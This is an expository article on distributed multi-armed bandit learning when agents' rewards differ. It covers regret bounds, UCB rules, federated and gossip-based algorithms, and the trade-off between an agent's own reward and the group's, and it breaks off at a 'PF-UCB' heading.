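# When agents' rewards differ: individual and collective optima in distributed learning

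## Agents, options and rewards that differ

In distributed learning, several agents learn at once, each gathering its own experience and possibly sharing some of it. An agent can be a phone, a server, a clinic or a person, and each has its own rewards. Often the agents all choose among the same options but get very different rewards from them. For example, a radio channel that is clear at one end of a city may be useless at the other. The best option for a given agent can therefore differ from the best option for the group, and an agent cannot tell whether it does from its own results alone.

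Most exact results on this problem come from the multi-armed bandit, the simplest mathematical model of learning by trial and error. Researchers first studied the model with a single learner, and almost every method for groups reuses the tools they developed for that case.

### A single learner

The learner has K options, known as arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a random reward between 0 and 1. Each arm has its own fixed reward distribution, which the learner does not know, and the learner sees only the reward from the arm it picks. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, traced the name "multi-armed bandit" to an imagined slot machine with several arms. An ordinary slot machine is called a "one-armed bandit" because it takes players' money. They thought clinical trials were a worthier setting, with several treatments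 of unknown effect and a long sequence of patients.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes the difficulty as a balance between staying with the option that has given the best rewards so far (exploitation) and trying others that might give better rewards later (exploration). The bandit isolates this trade-off because, according to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), it has no further structure to generalise across, so the learner learns nothing about one arm by playing another.

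Pure exploitation fails because the learner can abandon the best arm after one bad trial. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, B with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.6, and that each gives 0 otherwise. The learner tries each arm once and then always plays the one with the best average. If A gives 0 on its trial while B or C gives 1, A's average stays at 0 and the average of any arm that gave 1 stays above 0, so the learner never returns to A. This happens in about 13% of runs, and in those runs the learner's expected loss is at least 0.2 in every later round, compared with playing A.

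The standard measure of such losses is regret, the reward that the learner forgoes by not playing the best arm throughout:

$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{a_t}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the mean reward of arm k, $\mu^*$ is the highest of these means, and $a_t$ is the arm played in round t. The gap of arm k is $\Delta_k = \mu^* - \mu_k$. Regret grows in proportion to T if the learner keeps making the same mistake, but more slowly than T if it learns, and its average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

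Random exploration at a constant rate does not achieve this, since it adds a constant amount of regret per round. Exploring every arm equally for an initial stretch and then committing to the apparent winner does better. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that this method's regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ if the initial stretch has the right length. But the exploration schedule ignores the rewards, so the learner keeps testing B long after B is clearly worse.

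Upper-confidence-bound rules, or UCB rules, let the rewards steer the exploration. The best-known version is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced. After t rounds, of which $n_k$ went to arm k, the learner computes for each arm the index

$$\bar\mu_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_k}}$$

and plays the arm with the highest index. The first term is the arm's average reward so far. The second is an allowance for error, wide enough that for a given number of plays the true mean lies above the index with probability at most $t^{-4}$. An arm can therefore come out on top because it has paid well or because the learner has barely tried it. Say that after 100 rounds the learner has played A 70 times, C 20 times and B 10 times, with averages that match the true means. The indices are 1.16 for A, 1.28 for C and 1.06 for B,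 so the rule plays C next, even though A has the better average. (That an index can exceed 1 when no reward can gives an idea of how generous the allowance is early on.)

This works as long as the true means lie within their error allowances. The best arm's index is then at least $\mu^*$, and so is the index of any arm that the rule plays. But that arm's index is also at most its own mean plus twice its allowance, so its gap is at most twice its allowance. Because the allowance shrinks with every play, the rule stops playing an arm with gap $\Delta_k$ after about $8\ln T/\Delta_k^2$ plays. Each of those plays loses $\Delta_k$ in expected reward, so the arm's total loss is about $8\ln T/\Delta_k$, which is larger for smaller gaps.

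No rule can improve on logarithmic growth. Lai and Robbins considered every rule whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem, a condition that excludes rules like "always play A", which are perfect when A is best and terrible otherwise. For all the others they proved

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R(T)}{\ln T} \;\ge\; \sum_{k:\,\mu_k<\mu^*}\frac{\mu^*-\mu_k}{\mathrm{KL}(k,*)}$$

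where $\mathrm{KL}(k,*)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily data from arm k can be told apart from data from the best arm. For A, B and C above, the right-hand side is about 2.5. That is a regret of roughly 23 over 10,000 rounds, three quarters of it from C, which is hard to distinguish from A. The guarantee for UCB1 over the same 10,000 rounds is about 480. Both grow as the logarithm of T, but the constants are far apart, partly because the guarantee for UCB1 has to cover every possible reward distribution between 0 and 1. And if the gaps can be arbitrarily small, neither number is much use: for any rule and any T, some problem exists on which the regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

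### The reward table

With several agents, one list of means becomes a table with a row for each agent and a column for each arm. Hossain, Micha and Shah (2020), in *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, call it the reward matrix. The rewards are heterogeneous if some column contains different numbers, so that the same arm has different means for different agents. In this small example, agent 1 is the single learner from before:

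| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Agent 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

An agent's local best arm is the arm with the highest mean in its own row, which is A for agents 1 and 2 and B for agent 3. The global best arm is C, which has the highest average over all the agents. C is the second-best arm for every agent, while A and B each give at least one agent almost no reward. If all three agents play C, agents 1 and 2 each lose 0.2 a round relative to their local best arm, and agent 3 loses 0.3.

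The usual measure of an arm's value to the group is the average of its column. *Federated Multi-armed Bandits with Personalization* (Shi, Shen and Yang, 2021) uses this average, as does *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026), where each cell of the table holds several kinds of reward. This choice assumes that 0.1 of reward to one agent is worth as much as 0.1 to another.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a cellular network. The best channel for each phone is the one that works best at its location. The base station has to broadcast control information to everyone, so it needs the channel that works best on average over the whole area. Neither the base station nor any single phone can measure that average from its own location. Similarly, if agent 3's row in the table were the same as the other two, the global best arm would be A instead of C, but agent 1's rewards would not change.

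### Different rewards or different reach

Agents can settle on different arms even when their rewards are the same. *Distributed Bandits with Heterogeneous Agents* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that can each reach only some of the arms, where each arm has the same mean reward for every agent. Its example is advertising, where separate programs choose ads for related products from partly overlapping sets. Suppose all three rows of the table are 0.8, 0.1, 0.6, and agent 3 has no access to A. Agent 3 will settle on C and the others on A, and an observer who saw only their choices might think the agents had different preferences.

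*Cooperative Bandit Learning in Directed Networks with Arm-Access Constraints* (Makridis and Charalambous, 2026) uses a second table of ones and zeros to record which arms each agent can play. It then splits each agent's shortfall against the best arm overall into two parts. Agent 3 loses 0.2 a round because it cannot play A, and no learning can recover that loss. Any further loss, from playing B when it could have played C, counts as regret. A zero in the reward table, by contrast, means that the agent can play the arm but gets no reward from it. In the original example, agent 3 has to spend some rounds playing A to find this out.

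The distinction matters most for sharing data. When only reach differs, every observation of an arm is good evidence for everyone who can play it. Yang and colleagues have their agents broadcast what they observe, and they prove that the total regret is of order $\sum_k \ln T/\tilde\Delta_k$, where $\tilde\Delta_k$ is the smallest gap of arm k among the agents who can play it and also have a better arm. The sum is over arms rather than agent-arm pairs, so the group in effect incurs the regret of learning each arm only once. They also show that this order is the best possible.

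Makridis and Charalambous get logarithmic regret for every agent even when messages can travel only one way along some links. Each agent keeps a running total of rewards and a running count of plays for every arm, including those it cannot reach. Each round, it divides both numbers evenly among itself and the agents it can send to, and adds its own latest observation. It estimates an arm's mean reward by dividing the total by the count. Because agents split these numbers and never copy them, the sums over the whole network stay exact.

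If the same procedure ran on the three-agent table, most plays of A would come from agents 1 and 2. Agent 3 would therefore receive an estimate for A that was much too high and might abandon B for an arm that gives it no reward. In a third case, identical rewards can look different because agents' instruments differ in sensitivity.

### Who chooses, and for whom

The same reward table can describe three quite different situations.

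If each agent picks its own arm, doesn't affect the others' rewards, and cares only about its own, the table describes three separate bandit problems. Agents 1 and 2 choose A and agent 3 chooses B, for a combined reward of 2.5 per round, and C is irrelevant. The global best arm matters when the choices serve a common purpose. *Federated Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shi and Shen, 2021) models this case. A phone's measurement of a channel is only an observation, and the reward arises when the base station uses that channel for the whole area.

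In other cases, one choice applies to everybody. Hossain and colleagues mention a company making a decision that affects all its employees, and a conference deciding how to review papers. Here C yields a total of 1.8 a round, A yields 1.6 and B 1.1. Having to share an arm therefore lowers the best total from 2.5 to 1.8, and like agent 3's lack of access to A, this loss remains even when everyone knows the whole table. Learning is easier in one respect, since a single play shows every agent's reward from that arm and so gives information about a whole column of the table, whereas an agent acting alone learns about one cell. Deciding what to aim for is harder, because two of the three agents prefer A to C, and the group could also choose an arm by lottery.

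In the remaining case, an arm can serve only one agent at a time. *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2022) reviews this model, which is the usual one for radios that share a set of channels. Two devices that transmit on the same channel collide, and both get nothing. The best outcome is then an assignment of agents to different arms. In the example, agent 3 takes B, one of agents 1 and 2 takes A, and the other takes C, for a total of 2.3. The total is the same whichever of the two gets A, so maximizing it doesn't settle who should, and if both insist on A they both get zero. When the reward table is known, a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment. Otherwise, the agents have to learn their rewards and avoid each other at the same time. The survey reports that when each agent runs its own UCB rule, regret grows in proportion to T in some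 runs. Methods that coordinate do much better. For agents without a central controller, the best bound cited in *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Bandits with Parsimonious Hints* (Mirfakhar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is of order $M^2K\ln T$, where M is the number of agents.

### Regret needs an objective

For a single learner, "the best arm" has one meaning, and so does regret. When agents' rewards differ, both depend on whose rewards count. Hossain and colleagues make this point before they define any algorithm, and then measure regret by the loss in the product of the agents' expected rewards. Shi and Shen measure it against the global best arm, and Yang and colleagues against each agent's own best reachable arm. A logarithmic bound from one of these papers is therefore not directly comparable to a logarithmic bound from another.

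In the example, the two ways of counting reward can give very different losses. The table shows the total loss per round across the three agents for three patterns of play. The middle column counts the reward each agent actually receives. The last column follows Shi and Shen and credits each play with the arm's average reward over all the agents.

| Arms played by agents 1, 2, 3 | Loss in own reward | Loss in group-average reward |
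|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | 0 | 0.37 |
| C, C, C | 0.7 | 0 |
| A, A, A | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Agents that have learned their own rows perfectly, and act on them, have no regret in the middle column but about 3,700 over 10,000 rounds in the last column. Agents that have all converged on C have no regret in the last column but 7,000 in the middle column. Both groups have regret in one column even though neither has failed to learn anything.

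The objective also changes how hard the learning is. To maximize its own reward, agent 1 has to tell that A is better than C, across a gap of 0.2. For the group, the same two arms are the closest contenders, but C is better and the gap is only 0.07. The number of plays needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the group needs about nine times as much data at the same level of noise. When each agent plays its own arm, the group can establish that C is better on average only if it knows agent 3's reward from A, and agent 3 can learn this only by playing A, which gives it no reward.

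## Finding the option that is best on average

Agent 1 can't learn from its own rewards that C is the global best arm, however long it plays. If agent 3 were like the other two, agent 1's rewards would be the same, but A's group-average reward would be 0.2 above C's instead of 0.07 below it. Agent 1 will therefore play the same way in both cases. If it plays A in three quarters of the rounds and C in the rest, it loses 0.05 a round in group-average reward in either case, and any other split does worse in one of them. Over 10,000 rounds, agent 1 loses at least 500 in at least one case.

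*Regret Lower Bounds in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2023) proves a more general version. If some agents cannot communicate with the rest, there are two-armed problems on which every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T. An isolated agent may never find the best arm when rewards differ, although it would still find it, more slowly, if all agents had the same rewards.

The agents therefore have to estimate the column averages of the reward table together. (An agent that gave its own rewards extra weight, or a group that cared how evenly rewards were spread, would need to estimate something else.)

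### Averaging through a server

In Shi and Shen's model, agents report to a central server, and every message adds a fixed amount to the regret. As in their cellular example, the agents only take measurements, and the system earns the group average reward of whichever arm they play. In the "exact" version, the average is over a fixed set of M agents who all take part, so noise in the rewards is the only source of error.

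Fed1-UCB, the algorithm for this version, works by elimination. Every agent plays every remaining arm the same number of times and reports its average reward for each. The server averages the reports, giving each agent equal weight, and drops any arm whose average is clearly below the best. Agent 3 therefore has to keep playing A until the server drops it.

With high probability, an arm with gap $\Delta_k$ is eliminated by the time the agents have together played it about $96\sigma^2\ln T/\Delta_k^2$ times, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in a single reward. This total doesn't depend on the number of agents, M, because the average reward from M agents who each play an arm n times is as noisy as the average from one learner who plays it Mn times. Differences between agents add no noise, because the target is the average over exactly these agents. A larger group therefore finishes sooner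 but loses about as much in total, and the regret is of the same order as for a single learner who could observe the group average directly.

Shi and Shen simulated this with ten arms, a gap of 0.02 and five agents. The global best arm was not the local best for any agent. Leaving aside the penalty for messages, Fed1-UCB did almost as well as the single learner. With ten agents, the total regret was about the same and the search was shorter. A version that sent every raw observation to the server did far worse because it sent so many messages.

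### When the agents are a sample

Often the agents are only a sample of the people that the decision affects. A base station serves its whole area but gets measurements only from places where there are phones. In Shi and Shen's "approximate" model, arm k has a fixed mean $\mu_k$ over the whole population, and each agent's mean is a random draw around $\mu_k$ with spread $\sigma_c$. The arm that is best on average for the sampled agents may therefore not be best for the population, even if we know every sampled agent's mean rewards exactly. Shi and Shen call this the uncertainty from client sampling ("client" is their word for an agent).

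The best arm for a sample of agents can differ from the global best arm. In a population where two thirds of the agents have agent 1's rewards and one third have agent 3's, the average rewards are the same as in the original table, so C is the global best arm. If a share x of the sampled agents have agent 1's rewards, the sample averages are 0.8x for A, 0.9 − 0.8x for B and 0.6 for C. C has the highest sample average only if x is between 0.375 and 0.75.

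The right arm looks best only if a sample of three agents contains exactly two of agent 1's type, which happens with probability 12/27. If all three are of that type (8/27), A looks best. If one or none is (7/27), B looks best. The sample therefore picks the wrong arm with probability 15/27, or 56%, even though the server's information about these three agents is free of noise. Choosing an arm at random isn't much worse, since it would be wrong 67% of the time.

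With 30 agents, C looks best if between 12 and 22 of them are of agent 1's type. The chance of error is about 17%. Nearly all of this comes from samples with 23 or more such agents, in which A looks best. With 300 agents, the chance of error is about 0.1%.

In general, Shi and Shen bound the probability that M sampled agents misrepresent the population by

$$P(\text{wrong arm}) = O\!\left(K\exp\left(-\frac{M\Delta^2}{\sigma_c^2}\right)\right)$$

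where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and second-best arms in the population. For a rival to overtake the best arm, either the best arm's sample average must be at least $\Delta/2$ too low or the rival's must be at least $\Delta/2$ too high. An average of M draws has a spread of $\sigma_c/\sqrt{M}$, so each of these events has probability at most $\exp(-M\Delta^2/8\sigma_c^2)$, and adding up over the rivals gives the factor K. The published bound leaves out the 8. That makes no difference to how M has to grow with T, but it matters to anyone who wants to choose M. In the example, $\sigma_c$ is about 0.4, and the bound with the 8 in place asks for roughly 3,000 agents to bring the chance of error down to one in 10,000. An exact calculation asks for a little over 400.

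The bound also shows why the number of agents must grow with the number of rounds. If the sample favours the wrong arm, the agents settle on that arm and lose at least $\Delta$ in every later round, so the expected loss is roughly proportional to T times the probability of error. For the regret to be logarithmic, that probability has to shrink about as fast as 1/T. Setting $K\exp(-M\Delta^2/\sigma_c^2)$ equal to 1/T and solving for M gives

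$$M = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\Delta^2}\ln(KT)$$

In a population like the one in the example, any fixed number M of agents leaves a fixed chance of error and therefore a loss proportional to T. M also can't grow faster than log T, because every agent has to send at least one message and each message adds regret. So M has to grow like log T. But the formula for M contains the gap $\Delta$, which nobody knows at the start.

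### Recruiting agents along the way

Fed2-UCB, Shi and Shen's algorithm for the approximate model, gets around this by adding agents as it goes. In the version they recommend, it starts with two agents, adds four in phase 2, eight in phase 3, and so on. Each phase then runs as follows:

1. Every agent, old or new, plays each remaining arm $\kappa$ times, where $\kappa$ is a fixed number.
2. Each agent sends the server its average reward for each of these arms, over all its plays so far.
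3. The server averages the reports over the agents and works out an allowance for error.
4. It drops every arm whose average plus the allowance is no higher than the leading arm's average minus the allowance, and tells the agents which arms are gone.

When one arm is left, everyone plays it for the remaining rounds. The allowance in phase p is

$$B_p = \sqrt{6\sigma^2\eta_p\ln T} + \sqrt{\frac{6\sigma_c^2\ln T}{M_p}}$$

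where $M_p$ is the number of agents so far. The term with $\sigma$ covers the noise in the plays. Its factor $\eta_p$ shrinks as plays accumulate and takes into account that newcomers have played less. The term with $\sigma_c$ covers client sampling, and only more agents can reduce it. Without this term, the server could drop C for good on the evidence of a lopsided sample.

If the same number of agents joins in every phase, the proven regret bound is of order $\log^2 T$, because the agents already present keep playing bad arms while the sample grows. Doubling the number of new agents each phase reduces the bound to order $\log T$. The constants are large, though. In the example with T = 10,000, the client-sampling term doesn't become small enough to guarantee that A is eliminated until about 32,000 agents have joined.

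Shi and Shen simulated an easier case than the example above, with the spread between agents equal to the gap, at 0.02, rather than six times the gap. Fed2-UCB found the global best arm with slightly more regret than the single learner, again not counting communication. Of the three values of $\kappa$ they compared over 10,000 rounds, 50 did best. With $\kappa$ = 10, new agents arrived before the existing ones had learned much, and with $\kappa$ = 100 they arrived too slowly.

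The next experiment used film ratings by 2,113 users of MovieLens, a recommendation site, with 10,197 films divided at random into 100 groups that served as arms. With a fixed sample of 200 users, the regret kept rising because the best group for the sample was not the best for all users. With all 2,113 users, Fed1-UCB found the right group but built up a lot of regret while exploring. Fed2-UCB with $\kappa$ = 200 had much lower regret than either. Random groups of films are bound to have similar average ratings (the gap was only about 0.005), so this is a hard test of sampling but gives little evidence about real recommendations.

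### Averaging without a server

Some agents have no server to report to. *Federated Bandit* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of hospitals comparing treatments. Privacy rules make it hard to collect the patient data in one place, but each hospital may be willing to share its estimates with a few others. The hospitals' results differ because their patients, staff and equipment differ, and the paper defines a treatment's true quality as the average of what all hospitals observe. This assumes that the local biases cancel out. If every hospital overrated the same treatment, sharing estimates wouldn't help.

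Their algorithm, Gossip_UCB, relies on gossip, a standard way of computing averages over a network. In each round, one pair of neighbouring agents exchange their estimates of every arm. If agent i hears from agent j, it sets its estimate $\theta_i$ of an arm's group average to

$$\frac{\theta_i+\theta_j}{2} + (\text{its own new average} - \text{its own old average})$$

An agent that isn't in the chosen pair keeps its estimate and adds only the term in brackets.

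Suppose the three agents start with accurate estimates of their own rewards from A, which are 0.8, 0.8 and 0. After agents 2 and 3 average their estimates, the three estimates are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. After agents 1 and 2 do the same, they are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Each exchange keeps the sum at 1.6, so the estimates approach the true group average of 0.53 as the agents keep talking. If more plays lower agent 1's own average reward from 0.8 to 0.77, it subtracts 0.03 from its estimate, so that the estimates still add up to the sum of the three agents' own averages. This gives each agent equal weight regardless of how often it has played A, whereas the method of Makridis and Charalambous weights agents by their number of plays.

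Equal weights help only if every agent has enough data, so the agents in Gossip_UCB also tell each other how often they have played each arm. An agent that has fallen too far behind the others on an arm has to play it, regardless of the arm's index. Zhu and colleagues prove that, after an initial period, no agent has played an arm more than twice as often as any other agent.

An agent's estimate can then be wrong for two reasons. The local averages contain sampling error, which is at most about $\sqrt{2M\ln t/n}$ after n plays of the arm. The agents may also not have finished averaging, which adds a consensus error of at most $\sqrt{M}\lambda^t$, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for better-connected networks. The index each agent uses to choose its arm must allow for the sum of these errors. For three agents who can all communicate with each other, $\lambda$ is 0.5,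 and the consensus error is below 0.002 after ten rounds. Zhu and colleagues also simulated a network of ten agents with $\lambda$ of about 0.99, for which the bound takes around 570 rounds to fall below 0.01.

They prove that each agent's regret is of order $MK\ln T$ once $T$ is large. The growth with $M$ is odd, because averaging over more agents should reduce the noise. Later work has removed most of this extra dependence on $M$.

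Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 101,766 records of diabetes patients in US hospitals. They grouped the treatments into five arms and divided the records among three artificial hospitals. A treatment earned a reward of 1 if the patient returned to hospital after more than 30 days, and 0 if the patient returned sooner or never. Counting patients who never returned as failures is strange, but they argue that diabetes is chronic and that many of these patients had moved to other institutions. The test shows that the method runs on medical records, but it provides little evidence about which treatment is best. When they added random noise to protect patients' privacy, the regret grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the protection.

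### Links that come and go

Gossip_UCB needs a fixed network. Xu and Klabjan (2023), in *Decentralized Randomly Distributed Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit with Heterogeneous Rewards*, let the network change at random in every round, as it might with unreliable radio links. In one version, each pair of agents can communicate with probability p in each round, independently of other pairs and rounds (an Erdős–Rényi graph). During an initial burn-in period, the agents play the arms in turn and record which agents they hear from. After that, each agent stores the latest estimates it has received from every other agent and uses them whenever a link is down.

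The regret is again of order log T, but for Erdős–Rényi graphs the proof requires p to be high enough that the network is almost always connected. With ten agents, 10,000 rounds and a 7% chance that the guarantee fails, p has to be at least 0.993, so the guarantee applies only when the links are already very reliable.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Multi-Agent Bandits Over Erdős-Rényi Random Networks*, removed this condition. Their method works for any p above zero, and some pairs of agents may never be able to talk, provided that the possible links connect everybody. The agents combine gossip with elimination. Each one plays whichever remaining arm it has played least, and drops an arm when another is clearly better or when a neighbour has dropped it. After enough initial plays for information to get around, the allowance for error after n further plays of an arm is

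$$\sqrt{\frac{4\ln T}{Mn}} + \frac{4(\sqrt{M}+\tau)}{n}$$

where $\tau$ is roughly the number of rounds that the estimates need to mix. The sampling error now shrinks as M grows, as it should. It also shrinks more slowly with n than the consensus error does, so in a long enough run only the sampling error matters.

The regret from sampling error is proportional to $1/\Delta_k$, as it is for a single learner. The regret from consensus error is roughly independent of the gap $\Delta_k$, because the agents need a number of plays proportional to only $1/\Delta_k$ to get that error below the gap, and each play loses $\Delta_k$. Poor communication therefore adds about the same regret whether the arms are easy or hard to tell apart.

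The total regret over all $M$ agents is of order $\sum_k \ln T/\Delta_k$, plus network terms that grow with $M^2/p$. Liu and colleagues prove that the first part is unavoidable and argue informally that network terms of this kind are too. If the agents form a ring, information takes about $M/p$ rounds to travel all the way around, and all $M$ agents lose reward in the meantime.

In practice, the network terms can dominate for a long time. Liu and colleagues ran simulations with 16 agents, five arms, 10,000 rounds and links that worked 90% of the time. With these numbers, the formula's consensus error is larger than its sampling error until an agent has played an arm more than 4,000 times, but an agent plays each arm only 2,000 times on average. Their method still had lower regret than Xu and Klabjan's in these simulations and on MovieLens ratings.

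### When rewards change

So far each cell of the reward table has stayed fixed. If rewards can change, agents could restart learning after each change, but many changes don't affect which arm is best for the group. If agent 1's reward from A fell from 0.8 to 0.6 while agent 2's rose from 0.8 to 1, the average for A would be the same and C would still be the global best arm. If instead agent 3's reward from A rose from 0 to 0.3, the average for A would rise to 0.63 and A would overtake C. No agent's local best arm would have changed, so agents that looked only at their own local best arms would miss it.

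In *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (Peng, 2026), the agents ignore local changes. At regular intervals they compare the arms using only new data. Every agent plays each arm equally often, in random order, and all results count equally. The group switches only if the comparison shows that a different arm has the highest average. The resulting regret bound depends on how often the global best arm changes, but not on the number of local changes.

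The changes that do matter cause some loss under any method. Peng proves that each switch can force a loss of order $(K-1)/\Delta$ while the agents identify the new best arm. On other problems, each switch forces a loss of order $MD\Delta$ while the information spreads through a network that takes D rounds to cross.

The agents also lose some reward to the regular comparisons, even if nothing changes. Spacing the comparisons twice as far apart halves this loss, but the agents then take longer to notice a real switch. With the best spacing, the bound grows roughly with the square root of T times the number of switches, which is much faster than log T. The global best arm must also stay the same between switches for long enough for the agents to complete a comparison.

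In a simulation with 249 local changes and no change in the global best arm, Peng's method had a regret of 180. Two methods that restart after local changes had regrets of 18,016 and 18,992. They were sure to do badly, because they should have ignored every change in the simulation. A replay of MovieLens ratings is a fairer test, because the competing methods there also monitored the group average. Rewards drifted during the replay, and regret was measured against the arm that was best over the whole run. A variant of Peng's method that averages over a longer window had a regret of 2,710 and never switched by mistake. Three competitors had regrets between 3,053 and 3,868, with false-switch rates of 90% or more.

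### When agents join and leave

The global best arm can also change when agents join or leave, even if every agent's rewards stay fixed. If agent 3 left the original group, A would become the best arm for the remaining two. If two more agents like agent 1 joined, the average for A would rise to 0.64, again ahead of C.

Xu (2026), in *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems*, studies groups like this, in which all the agents present play the same arm and share all their data. Each newcomer arrives with a rough estimate of its own rewards, perhaps from earlier training, and a known limit on how wrong that estimate can be. The group relies on this estimate until the newcomer's own observations are more precise. For each arm, the group adds up the estimates and uncertainties of everyone present to get an index, and it plays the arm with the highest index.

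The regret is at most twice the sum of the newcomers' entry errors, plus the regret incurred while learning about them after they arrive. Xu also proves that, for any method in which the agents act together, there are problems on which the regret is at least half the sum of the entry errors. For example, when newcomers stay for a single round, their rewards help determine which arm is best in that round, but nobody can learn about those rewards in time. If one newcomer arrives every ten rounds with an entry error of 0.2, the regret from entry errors is at least 100 over 10,000 rounds in the worst case, and it grows in proportion to T.

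Large groups are usually safer, because each newcomer has less influence on the average. In a group of 3,000 with the same mix as the original three, more than 1,000 agents of agent 1's type would have to join before A overtook C. Xu shows that if one arm stays ahead by a fixed gap, and the uncertainty per agent eventually stays small compared with that gap, the group settles on that arm and stops accumulating regret. New agents may keep arriving with inaccurate estimates, but the errors are too small to change the group's choice.

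## Weighing an agent's own reward against the group's

A phone that always used the globally best channel might be unable to send its own data, so Shi and colleagues looked for an objective that accounts for both the phone's needs and the base station's. They reason the same way about recommender systems. A local server has too few customers to judge an item's popularity well, but its customers may differ from everyone else's.

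### The mixed reward

A single number α between 0 and 1 sets the balance. If arm k has mean reward $\mu_{k,m}$ for agent m and group average $\bar\mu_k$, its mixed reward for agent m is

$$\mu'_{k,m} = \alpha\,\mu_{k,m} + (1-\alpha)\,\bar\mu_k$$

At α = 1 each agent has a separate bandit problem, and at α = 0 all agents look for the global best arm. Regret now compares each agent's play with the arm that has the highest mixed reward for that agent, so agents can have different targets.

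The group average includes the agent's own reward, so that reward has a total weight of more than α. In a group of M agents, its weight is $\beta = \alpha + (1-\alpha)/M$, and every other agent's reward has weight $\gamma = (1-\alpha)/M$. With three agents and α = 0.25, an agent's own reward has weight 0.5 and each other agent's reward has weight 0.25.

In the three-agent example, everyone plays C when α is 0. By moving from C to A, agent 1 gains 0.2 of its own reward but moves to an arm whose group average is 0.067 lower. The move pays once 0.2α is greater than 0.067(1 − α), which happens when α exceeds 0.25. Agent 3 would gain more by leaving C, since B pays it 0.3 extra, but B's group average is 0.233 below C's. Agent 3 therefore stays on C until α exceeds 0.4375. Between the two thresholds, agents 1 and 2 play A and agent 3 plays C. The losses per round, summed over the three agents,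 are:

| α | Arms played by agents 1, 2, 3 | Loss in own reward | Loss in group-average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | C, C, C | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.4375 | A, A, C | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| above 0.4375 | A, A, B | 0 | 0.37 |

So α can vary continuously, but it has only three distinct effects on behavior. Agents that know the whole reward table behave the same way at α = 0.5 as at α = 1.

For agents that are still learning, the exact value matters more. At α = 0.3, A's mixed reward for agent 1 is only 0.013 above C's, compared with 0.2 at α = 1. At the same level of noise, agent 1 needs 225 times as much data to tell them apart. (A wrong choice also costs it very little at α = 0.3, at least in mixed reward.)

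If agent 3 plays C instead of B, the mixed reward formula credits it with the average reward that the group would get if everyone played C. Agents don't pass rewards to each other, so agents 1 and 2 get nothing extra. Crediting agents this way makes sense if their choices also serve a common purpose, like the base station's broadcasts, but it is less clear why an agent with no such purpose should accept it.

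### Learning for oneself and for others

Agent 1 can't observe the other agents' part of its mixed reward, so the agents depend on each other for data. Shi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting regret. It covers the same class of algorithms as Lai and Robbins's bound for a single learner. For rewards with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of variance 1, it is

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R(T)}{\ln T} \;\ge\; \sum_{m}\sum_{k\ne k^*_m} 2\Delta'_{k,m}\,\max\left\{\left(\frac{\beta}{\Delta'_{k,m}}\right)^2,\;\left(\frac{\gamma}{\Delta'_k}\right)^2\right\}$$

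Here $k^*_m$ is the arm with the highest mixed reward for agent m, $\Delta'_{k,m}$ is the gap in mixed reward between that arm and arm k, and $\Delta'_k$ is the smallest such gap among the agents for whom k is not the best arm.

The term with β is the loss from what agent m must learn for itself. Even if it already knows every other agent's mean rewards, it is still uncertain about its own reward from arm k, which has weight β. To rule the arm out, it must play it about $2\beta^2\ln T/(\Delta'_{k,m})^2$ times, losing $\Delta'_{k,m}$ each time.

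The term with γ is the reward agent m loses by learning what other agents need to know. Suppose that another agent knows everything about arm k except agent m's reward from it, which only agent m can learn. The other agent gives this reward a weight of only γ, but it may need a very precise estimate if its own gap is small. The agent with the smallest gap needs agent m to play the arm the most times, and on each play agent m loses reward equal to its own gap.

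At α = 0.3, B is 0.33 below agent 1's best arm, so agent 1 needs only about 5 ln T plays to rule out B for itself. But for agent 3, B is only 0.07 below C, and B's group average depends partly on the rewards agents 1 and 2 get from it. Agent 1 therefore has to play B about 20 ln T times, mostly for agent 3's benefit.

Sharing all the data would not remove this burden. Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022), in *Collaborative Learning in Kernel-based Bandits for Distributed Users*, point out that an agent exploring only for itself may settle on its own best option too quickly for the others to ever get enough data about the options that matter to them. They study a continuous range of options, such as the settings of a text predictor, and give each agent its own α. Their algorithm alternates between periods when the agents explore for the whole group and periods when each chooses what looks best for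 itself. They prove that, for common kinds of smooth reward function, no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

Shi and colleagues' lower bound is too weak when α is small. It assumes that only one agent's rewards are uncertain at a time, whereas in practice the noise from all the agents adds up. At α = 0, it is too low by a factor of M. They conjectured a stronger condition, which for Gaussian rewards of variance 1 becomes

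$$\frac{\beta^2}{n_{k,m}} + \sum_{j}\frac{\gamma^2}{n_{k,j}} \;\le\; \frac{(\Delta'_{k,m})^2}{2\ln T}$$

where $n_{k,j}$ is the expected number of times that agent j plays arm k, and the sum is over the other agents for whom k is not the best arm. The left side is the variance of agent m's estimate of the arm's mixed reward, leaving out the agents who play the arm most of the time anyway. The condition requires this variance to be small compared with the square of the gap.

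### PF-UCB

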